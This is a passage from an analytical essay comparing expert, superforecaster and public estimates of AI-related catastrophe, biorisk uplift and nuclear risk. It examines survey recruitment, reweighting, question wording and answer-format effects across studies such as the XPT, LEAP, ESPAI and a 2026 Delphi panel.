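| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row had two parts. AI companies would keep their models' internal data private and protect the models against "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders. The experts thought the two measures together would remove most of the added risk.

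In the second and third rows, the experts estimated a slightly lower risk from an AI that lets half of all non-experts make a live virus than from one that does well on a test, although the first sounds more dangerous. The difference could be chance, but it suggests that the estimates are better evidence that experts expected AI to multiply the risk several times than of how the risk differs between abilities.

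Superforecasters gave similar answers, largely closing their usual gap with the experts. A smaller exercise had the same result. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI help with making viruses and planning attacks could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians. The short horizon can't fully explain the agreement, because in the XPT the two groups' estimates of AI extinction were furthest apart, as a ratio, for the nearest date. Perhaps the groups found it easier to agree about a specific disaster with a known mechanism.

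Both groups were wrong about the timing. Most experts expected the abilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. FRI then tested existing models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025. Evidently, neither years of work in biology nor a record of accurate forecasts helped much in forecasting the progress of AI.

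### A laboratory trial

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether language models help novices in a real laboratory, which a model's test scores don't show. Half of the 153 novices could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models. The main measure was how many completed three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known.

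| | Success with the internet only | Success with language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists made the worst predictions, although they knew the most about the tasks. One possible reason is that people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. But with only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups could partly be due to chance.

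The trial's result is also less clear than the percentages suggest, because about five novices succeeded in one group and four in the other. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with access to the models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

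The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidental leaks, that would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%. When they made this estimate, AI had already matched the virologists on the test, which the experts in FRI's earlier study had said would raise the annual risk to 1.5%. The later group contained different people and a larger share of superforecasters, but its estimate was no higher than the earlier group's baseline, even though its question covered more events. People's predictions of how an event would change their estimates may therefore be unreliable.

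After Parry's team told the forecasters the results, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The middle half of the original answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. That 200-fold range is far larger than any difference between experts and superforecasters in the biology studies.

None of these numbers can substitute for a biosecurity expert's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. An AI catastrophe would kill about 800 million people, 8,000 times the 100,000-death threshold in FRI's study. The estimates in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, hundreds of times fewer than in an AI catastrophe. The studies also counted epidemics unrelated to AI.

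The time period differs too. An annual risk of 1.5% sounds low beside a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, but if it stayed constant, it would add up to 14% over ten years and 68% over 75. A biologist could therefore think that a serious AI-assisted epidemic is likely this century and that one killing a tenth of humanity is very unlikely. In the XPT, both experts and superforecasters considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

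### Nuclear experts

If the gap between AI experts and superforecasters also appears in forecasts of another danger, it probably doesn't come from something peculiar to AI or to the people who worry about it. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a 2024 study by FRI and the Open Nuclear Network, Williams, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

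The median estimate was 5% among 110 nuclear experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters, a fivefold difference. In the XPT, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI extinction and six times for AI catastrophe.

The organisers recruited the experts through nuclear policy networks, staff pages, bylines on relevant reports, and referrals. They asked each person to suggest two people they largely agreed with and two they largely disagreed with, as a precaution against recruiting from a single social circle. They emailed 514 people directly. In total, 239 people registered, 171 had enough experience, and 110 completed the first survey. The median expert spent about seven and a half hours on the study's two surveys.

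Ties to effective altruism probably explain very little of this gap on nuclear risk, since the organisers recruited through ordinary professional channels. Such ties are therefore less convincing as the main explanation for the gap on AI, although they may still add to it. Self-selection could still affect the nuclear estimates, since people who worry more about nuclear war may be more likely to work in nuclear policy. The superforecasters may also be the unusual group. FRI drew them from much the same pool in both studies, and if they tend to give low probabilities to unprecedented events, they would differ from almost any group of experts.

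The public gave the highest median estimate, 10%. The experts were therefore less worried than the public but more worried than the superforecasters. An older pair of surveys found almost no difference between experts and non-experts. Williams and colleagues report that 11 nuclear experts gave a median probability of 29% for nuclear war within 50 years, while 23 non-experts gave 30%.

The superforecasters' numbers are not very stable either. In the XPT, they gave a 1.8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing about 800 million people by 2050. Two years later, a similar group gave a lower probability to a disaster that needed to kill only about 10 million. The later deadline in the XPT explains only a little of this difference. Changes in world events, the question wording or the participants could explain the rest, and any of these could also affect estimates of AI risk.

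Skilled forecasters also disagree with each other. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight people with excellent records who in March 2022 estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%, a factor of four million. All eight had the same kind of expertise and answered the same question at about the same time, so differences in discipline, wording or date cannot explain the range.

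The nuclear figures can't be compared directly with estimates of AI catastrophe, because they concern a different cause and use a threshold of 10 million deaths. They are useful mainly for comparing the size of the gaps between groups.

### Security specialists on AI

No published survey appears to have collected estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe from cybersecurity or national security specialists as a group. Several recent surveys cover related subjects.

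The closest LEAP comes to a study of security experts is its ninth wave. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, this wave covered the catastrophe question, a smaller AI disaster, financial losses from cybercrime, the decline of democracy in large economies, and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. These are security questions, but LEAP's experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and AI policy researchers, whose views may differ from those of security specialists.

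The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed people who work on security. Nearly 450 geostrategists and foresight experts answered in November and December 2025, and the scenarios they pointed to for the next ten years included AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. This forecast of capability can't be converted into an estimate of risk, because the economists' survey showed that such forecasts reveal little about the consequences a person expects.

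Cybersecurity specialists see AI as a growing problem. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey on cybersecurity, 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of the previous year, and the share who said their organisations assessed the security of AI tools rose from 37% to 64%. But someone who agrees with the 87% could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% or at 20%, because the fastest-growing risk may still be small, and even a large one, such as frequent theft from banks, might never kill anyone.

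## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP comes closer than earlier studies of AI risk to comparing experts from different disciplines who were recruited in the same way. FRI launched the panel in June 2025 and sends it five or six forecasting questions about once a month. Computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers all answer the same questions in the same weeks. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that FRI looked for the prominent people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. An economist or computer scientist could get onto its lists without any interest in existential risk, whereas the XPT's experts had applied to spend months debating it.

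### How FRI found its experts

FRI drew up a separate list for each profession. For computer science, it listed the 200 most cited authors on AI, 100 highly cited authors earlier in their careers, and the lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two leading conferences. For economics, it listed highly cited authors on growth, technology and AI, and current and former members of the Clark Center's American panel. For industry, it listed technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, and people credited on leading AI models. For policy, it randomly chose up to five researchers from each of 62 think tanks and think-tank programmes. FRI also invited people whom *TIME* had named among the most influential in AI.

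The original lists didn't produce enough participants, so FRI added more names from similar sources.

| Profession | Original list | Expanded list | Took part | Share of expanded list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

These rates are low, but the panel requires a much larger commitment than a single survey. FRI asks experts to answer every month for at least three years and pays them $2,000 a year if they complete everything. Recruitment was similar across the professions but not identical. Policy researchers were about three times as likely as industry staff to take part. The lists also differed in how prominent their members were, since a randomly chosen think-tank researcher may be less well known than a much-cited professor.

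FRI also recruited through referrals, asking people it had invited to name two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This produced 172 more invitations. Referred experts had to qualify for one of the other lists or have enough academic citations, a rule that excluded only seven of those who enrolled. The panel had 339 experts in total, 59 more than in the table, presumably because the table omits most of the people who came through referrals.

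FRI then sorted everyone by their main current job, so a computer scientist it had found through a citation list moved to the industry group if they worked at an AI company. After this step the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

Under this sorting, "industry" describes where members worked more than their discipline. Industry members with citation records had a median of 9,100 citations, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists, so many were evidently accomplished researchers. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If staff at these frontier companies have unusual views, as the interviews by Field and colleagues suggested, the answers of the other 56 members could mask them.

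### Reweighting and its limits

The experts who joined differed from those on the original lists in some ways that could affect their forecasts.

| Characteristic | Original lists | Respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Work at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Live in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

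People with ties to effective altruism were twice as common among respondents as on the lists. FRI defined such ties broadly, to include past funding of the person's employer and any work focused on AI safety or existential risk. The 28% therefore counts some people who would not call themselves effective altruists.

To correct for these differences, FRI used raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Suppose 100 people respond and 28 of them have ties to effective altruism, but the target is 14. Each of those 28 gets a weight of 0.5, and each of the other 72 gets a weight of about 1.19, so the total is still 100. Correcting the next characteristic, such as the share of people at top AI labs, usually disturbs the first correction, because few people at those labs may have ties to effective altruism. The procedure therefore repeats the corrections until the weighted totals are close to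 all the targets. FRI did this for experience, age, gender, continent, education, lab employment, ties to effective altruism and profession, with each profession counting for a quarter of the result.

The weights hardly changed the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that the expert median for a typical question didn't move at all, and the largest change was 0.38 standard deviations. An excess of effective altruists on the panel therefore can't explain much of what LEAP's experts predicted about AI progress in the first three waves. But those waves didn't ask about catastrophe. Effective altruists could agree with the other experts about how many taxis will be self-driving in 2030 and still give a much higher chance of catastrophe.

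Raking also assumes that the people who answered are like the people with the same characteristics who didn't. Staff at top labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of the original lists, so raking has to count each of their answers more than twice. But it can't recover opinions that are missing from the sample. If the lab employees who expected the fastest progress were too busy to join, weighting would give their more cautious colleagues more influence and move the result further from the truth.

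### Similar forecasts from four professions

The first three waves ran from summer to autumn 2025 and covered AI's capabilities, its use in science, and its spread through society. Fourteen of the questions had a clear direction, meaning that a particular answer implied faster progress or greater impact. Most asked about several dates, and some asked for low and high estimates as well as a middle one, which gave 68 forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared the six possible pairs of the four professions on each forecast, and only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant.

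They used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the order of the answers instead of their averages. To compare economists with computer scientists, it pairs each economist with each computer scientist and counts how often the economist gave the higher number. If the professions think alike, the economist should be higher in about half the pairs. A result counts as significant if chance would produce a split that uneven less than 5% of the time. Even if all four professions had identical views, about 20 of the 408 comparisons should therefore come out as significant.

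Thirty-two comparisons passed, somewhat more than the 20 expected by chance. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce that many only about one time in a hundred. But they were far from independent, since an economist who expects slow progress in 2027 will usually expect it in 2030 too, and each economist is compared with all three other professions. A few real disagreements, or a few clusters of chance results, could easily account for the extra 12. Murphy's team reasonably concluded that there were no systematic differences, which counts against the popular idea that economists doubt AI progress and company staff are overly excited about it.

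A test can also miss a real difference if the groups are too small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 63 computer scientists, 57 industry staff, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers took part in the second wave. By a standard approximation, a test comparing two groups of 60 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if members of one profession give the higher answer in about 65% of cross-profession pairs. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, that is a gap of roughly half a standard deviation. The test would usually miss much smaller differences.

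In random pairs of one expert and one superforecaster, the expert gave the faster forecast about 55% of the time on average, ignoring ties. A gap that small between two professions would be statistically significant in only about 15% of comparisons. If every pair of professions differed by that much, the 408 comparisons should have produced around 60 significant results, almost twice as many as they did. The professions therefore seem to differ from one another less, on average, than experts differ from superforecasters. That average could still hide a large disagreement on one or two questions.

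LEAP's design may have made the professions look more alike. Everyone saw the same background information and, where it existed, the same past data, sometimes on a chart where they could drag their forecast. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that shared information makes forecasts less independent. An economist and an engineer who start from the same line on a chart may give closer forecasts than they would in conversation. Shared information can't be the whole explanation, because superforecasters saw the same material and still differed significantly from experts in about three forecasts out of ten.

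In most of the forecasts where experts and superforecasters differed, superforecasters expected less progress, and the differences were sometimes large. The median expert expected self-driving vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of newly approved medicines in 2040, compared with 25% for experts.

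Experts within the same profession disagreed about AI progress far more than the professions differed from one another. For example, the panel estimated the chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. The median answer was 60%, and the professions gave broadly similar forecasts. But a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less, and another quarter at 81% or more. On questions where people could express their uncertainty, disagreement between individuals made up 51% of the total variation, and each person's own uncertainty made up the other 49%.

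The 14 questions covered subjects such as mathematics tests, electricity use, investment and AI companions, so the answers don't show that the professions agree about catastrophe. In FRI's study of economic forecasts, economists and AI experts agreed about AI's abilities but not about their effects. The professions could likewise agree about AI's abilities but disagree about its risks.

### A misreported question about rapid progress

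LEAP's first wave included a question that seemed to measure how likely experts thought very rapid progress was. The question described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-winning novels, do years of research in days or weeks, and outperform any human software engineer. FRI reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, and it used the figure to argue that experts expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies did.

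Two readers then pointed out on an online forum that nobody had been asked for that probability. Respondents had instead forecast what percentage of LEAP's panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. This is a forecast of a vote share, which can be very different from a probability. For example, someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

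A panelist might give rapid progress a 10% chance and think that 90% of the panel would recognize it if it happened, while 15% would say it had happened even if it hadn't. She would then expect about 23% of the panel to say it had happened (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%). Her answer would match the published figure, although her own probability is less than half as high. A colleague who makes the same assumptions about the panel but gives rapid progress a 40% chance still thinks it probably won't happen. If he gives the most likely share rather than the expected share, he will answer 15%, which is lower than her answer even though he thinks rapid progress is more likely.

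LEAP scores such questions by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible shares, which for the colleague was 45%. Probably few people worked this out while reading several pages of scenario descriptions. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. Others probably did too, since FRI's own report had described the answers as probabilities.

FRI accepted the criticism and changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the format, arguing that even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, FRI can count the votes, score the forecasts and reward accuracy. The critics agreed that this was useful but thought FRI should also have asked for a plain probability. FRI replied that the problem did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which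 rested on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair for the comparisons between professions, since this was one of 14 questions.

The 23% average is hard to interpret because it probably mixes vote shares with probabilities. It may still be close to what experts believed, since the median answer was 20%, the same as the median probability that LEAP's economists assigned to rapid progress in February 2026. But those economists represent only one profession, and they answered several months later.

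The critics also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow scenario had household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which one critic considered very unlikely by 2030. Because the question was only which scenario would match best, a future with almost no progress would still count as slow. A high figure for "slow" therefore doesn't mean that experts expected the slow scenario as described.

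### When experts and superforecasters expect AGI

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about AGI in LEAP's eighth wave. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

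Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI existed. The median was 80% in both groups. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, assuming that it did, and both dates come from those answers. For experts, the chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% (half of 80%) than to 50%.

If a majority did come to agree that AGI existed, the median expert saw a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. These figures leave out the one-in-five chance that the panel won't agree on it this century. With that included, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The experts' answers therefore point to roughly the late 2050s, rather than 2050, as the time by which AGI is more likely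 than not, although medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

This question also depends on a future vote, like the one about rapid progress. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues would argue about it until 2045 might give the later year. The answers are easier to interpret than those to the earlier question, though, because FRI asked for a probability and a date instead of a vote share.

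The three-year gap between experts and superforecasters is small compared with the disagreement among the experts, the middle half of whose typical forecasts spanned 26 years. Superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did in LEAP, whereas in the XPT, which used a different definition, they had expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did. They also expected faster progress on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on software tasks of different lengths. The median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the public by 2037.

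Some of this may reflect a change of mind. FRI hadn't asked LEAP for AGI dates before, but it had asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, and it repeated that question in the eighth wave. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which higher levels stand for more important technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

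| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages include only people who answered both times, so the shift can't be due to a change in membership, even though 23% fewer experts completed the second wave than the first. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. Nine months of AI progress did more to bring these groups together on AI's impact than months of debate in the XPT had done on extinction, although impact is a much less contentious subject.

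About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level. A higher level doesn't mean greater danger, since a technology as important as electricity could be mostly good. In the same wave, 70% of superforecasters, 58% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

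### Major harm and catastrophe

In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents answered direct questions about harm from AI. One was how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

Superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts for AI catastrophe in the XPT, but here they gave the higher estimate. The difference in threshold probably matters, because accidents and attacks that kill 50 people happen often enough for a forecaster to start from past cases, which isn't possible for an event that kills a tenth of humanity. Panelists most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The public's lower estimate fits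 its forecasts of slower AI progress. The public sample consists mostly of unusually engaged participants in FRI's earlier studies, whom FRI weighted to resemble the American population, so it may not represent people who rarely think about forecasting.

For the larger disaster, FRI used the same definition of AI catastrophe as in the XPT and asked panelists to assume either slow or rapid progress by 2030. The scenarios were similar to those in the first wave, but the earlier mistake doesn't affect these results, because panelists only had to imagine each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the median expert's answers:

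| Assumed progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2030, the estimate is about twelve times higher under rapid progress than under the mildest of FRI's scenarios, and for the two later dates it is about five times higher. The assumed speed of AI progress therefore made almost as much difference to the experts' long-run estimates as the choice between AI experts and superforecasters made in the XPT. The 10% estimate is for rapid progress, which most panelists probably didn't expect, and the 2% estimate is for the mildest scenario, so quoting either without its condition is misleading.

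If a panelist was unsure how fast AI would progress, their overall estimate would fall between the figures for slow and rapid progress, provided that their estimate for moderate progress did too. How close it came to 10% would depend on how likely they thought rapid progress was. In the first three waves, the four professions had given similar forecasts of progress. If their forecasts were still similar in 2026, any large gap between their estimates of catastrophe would have to come from different views about the effects of fast or slow progress.

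The published summary doesn't show whether such a gap exists. It gives one set of catastrophe figures for all the experts, without separate medians for the professions or for superforecasters. Those medians would be among the most useful numbers LEAP could provide on AI risk, because they would compare professions on catastrophe itself, with the wording, date and recruitment nearly constant.

FRI also asked for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. With rapid progress, the median expert's estimate was 15%, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. FRI used each person's two estimates to calculate the share of the total risk they attributed to AI. The median share among experts was about two-thirds if progress was rapid and about 30% if it was slow.

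These shares depend on what counts as caused by AI. Panelists who gave AI a large share argued that it would be involved in almost every path to disaster. Those who gave it a smaller share thought that dangers unrelated to AI were substantial. Two people who agreed on the chance of an engineered pandemic could give AI different shares if only one of them counted a pandemic as caused by AI when the attacker had used a chatbot.

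Panelists with high and low estimates agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous because it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to come first and frighten governments into imposing protections. On that view, the harmful event that most experts and superforecasters expected by 2050 could make a catastrophe less likely.

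## Changing the question while keeping the respondents

When two surveys put different questions to different people, a gap between their results could come from the people or from the questions. A researcher can separate the two by randomly splitting a single list of, say, 1,000 people and sending each half a different wording of the question. Both halves will contain about the same mix of professions and temperaments, and any bias in recruiting the 1,000 will affect both equally. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the wording.

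The XPT did the reverse by asking two groups the same question, and their estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of eight. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience a lightly edited ESPAI question and got a median about ten times ESPAI's. Differences in wording would have to change estimates by roughly as much to be a serious rival explanation for the spread in published numbers.

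### Three wordings of the extinction question

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
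| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity. People could also use AI they fully control to design a weapon that kills everyone. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, yet respondents gave it a higher mean probability and twice the median. People often judge a specific story to be more likely than the general event that includes it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves.

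The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, and the much smaller 2022 groups gave the same two medians. But the doubling of the median makes the effect look bigger than it was, since the mean rose by only a fifth. About 51% of the people who saw the loss-of-control version gave at least 10%, compared with 41% for the version with the lowest share, so the median only just reached 10%. Respondents choose 5% and 10% much more often than the numbers in between, so moving about a tenth of them was enough to double the median.

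Adding a deadline of 100 years made little difference. The mean was 1.8 points lower, which could be chance, and the median didn't change. Respondents may have put nearly all of the risk in the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. Either way, the lack of a deadline in ESPAI's best-known question probably doesn't explain why its median was so far above the superforecasters' figure for 2100.

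Each respondent who answered one of these versions was also supposed to answer the five-outcome question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which allows a comparison within the same individuals. The mean for the extremely bad outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% in the first row above. The five-outcome question would be expected to produce the higher mean, because respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist, and the worst category could include disasters short of extinction. The median was 5% in both cases, so the difference comes mostly from people with high estimates. Someone who would write 50% in an empty box may write less when dividing 100% among five outcomes.

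### Every task or every occupation

In the same survey, wording had a much larger effect on timelines. Grace's team asked 1,714 respondents when machines would be able to do every task (HLMI) and another 774 when they would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. But the average forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

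This wasn't a fluke of one round. The two dates were 2061 and 2138 in the 2016 survey, and 2060 and 2164 in 2022.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of obstacles to automation. Some may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions asked only about what would be feasible.

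Grace's team also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years for each. The other half were given fixed numbers of years and estimated the probabilities. The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on ESPAI's first round, describes similar effects in all the prediction questions and adds that there is no clear guidance on which form gives more accurate forecasts.

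Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the answers before anyone had averaged them or fitted curves to them. These are some of the medians:

| | Years until a 50% chance (people given probabilities) | Chance within 20 years (people given years) |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

The people in the right-hand column gave every task a 30% chance within 20 years, when they should have given it 50% if the form of the answer made no difference. Their median reached 50% only at 40 years. For every occupation, their median was still 10% at 50 years.

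The right-hand column matters most for risk estimates because it contains probabilities. Two random samples of published AI researchers gave probabilities of 30% and 2% to events that are, read literally, almost the same. The first estimate is 15 times the second, a ratio nearly twice that between AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. Technical training evidently doesn't prevent large wording effects, at least when people have only a few minutes to answer a question about the distant future.

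Respondents may have understood the occupations question in different ways. Adamczewski found that their forecasts for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, while forecasts about tasks were less polarized. He preferred to pool the two questions and use the median instead of the mean, which gave a 50% chance by 2073, though he had very low confidence that the median was the better choice. He also found that the tasks result, 2047, had been reported far more widely than the later occupations result.

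### Percentages and odds

FRI found a far larger effect when it changed how members of the public expressed their estimates. During the XPT, it surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Williams. When asked for percentages, they gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100.

In a follow-up survey, FRI gave the same respondents examples of unlikely events with their odds, and asked them to answer in odds too. Their estimates of extinction from AI came out nearly six orders of magnitude lower, which would take a starting estimate of 2% down to one in tens of millions. Estimates of extinction from all causes and of catastrophes also fell steeply.

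Nobody's opinion of AI could plausibly have changed that much between the two surveys. Either one of the methods badly misrepresented what people believed, or most of them had no settled number in mind and were influenced by the format. People usually use percentages for everyday uncertainties, such as who will win an election, and someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible may still type 1 or 2 because those numbers look very low. People mostly see long odds used for lotteries and lightning strikes.

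The lower answers are not necessarily the true ones. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing chances in the "1 in X" format, because readers may think a bigger X means a bigger risk and conclude that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. Respondents can also easily divide their probability by a thousand by adding three zeros to X.

FRI changed both the answer format and the examples, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the fall in estimates. A list of very unlikely events suggests that a very low answer is normal. One reader of the results proposed a test that would swap the examples. People answering in percentages would see some very unlikely events, such as a fatal lightning strike, while people answering in odds would see only likelier ones, such as a die landing on five. If the examples caused the fall, the people using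 percentages should give the lower estimates. There doesn't appear to be a published result from such a test.

No one appears to have published the same experiment on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, giving a personal view, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since an effect that shrank from six orders of magnitude to three would still be a factor of a thousand.

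The tournament's results give some support to the FRI employee. XPT participants were willing to write very small percentages when they thought something was very unlikely, so they were not treating 1% as the lowest possible answer. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001% (1 in a million), and the experts' median for extinction from natural causes by 2100 was 0.004%. ESPAI's respondents seem more susceptible to this effect, since they answered quickly and in round percentages. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to these respondents to some extent, though they think quantitative training could reduce it.

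Even if the question format strongly affects experts' estimates, that may not explain why they disagree with superforecasters. If answering in odds cut both groups' estimates to a tenth, the experts' figure would still be eight times the superforecasters'. That ratio would change only if the format changed one group's estimates by a larger factor than the other's. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so it is still unclear whether the format explains the disagreement.

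### The 2026 Delphi study

The highest recent figures for near-term catastrophe come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers anonymously in several rounds. Between rounds, panelists see the spread of answers and the written reasons for them, and can revise their own. The aim is to clear up misunderstandings without letting the most senior or confident people dominate. This panel answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 members completed all three rounds.

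The risks included discrimination, fraud, environmental harm and AI pursuing its own goals. For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations added no new protections and once assuming that they added "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The table shows the average number of points the experts gave to the catastrophic level for some of the risks.

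| Risk | No new protections | Pragmatic protections |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

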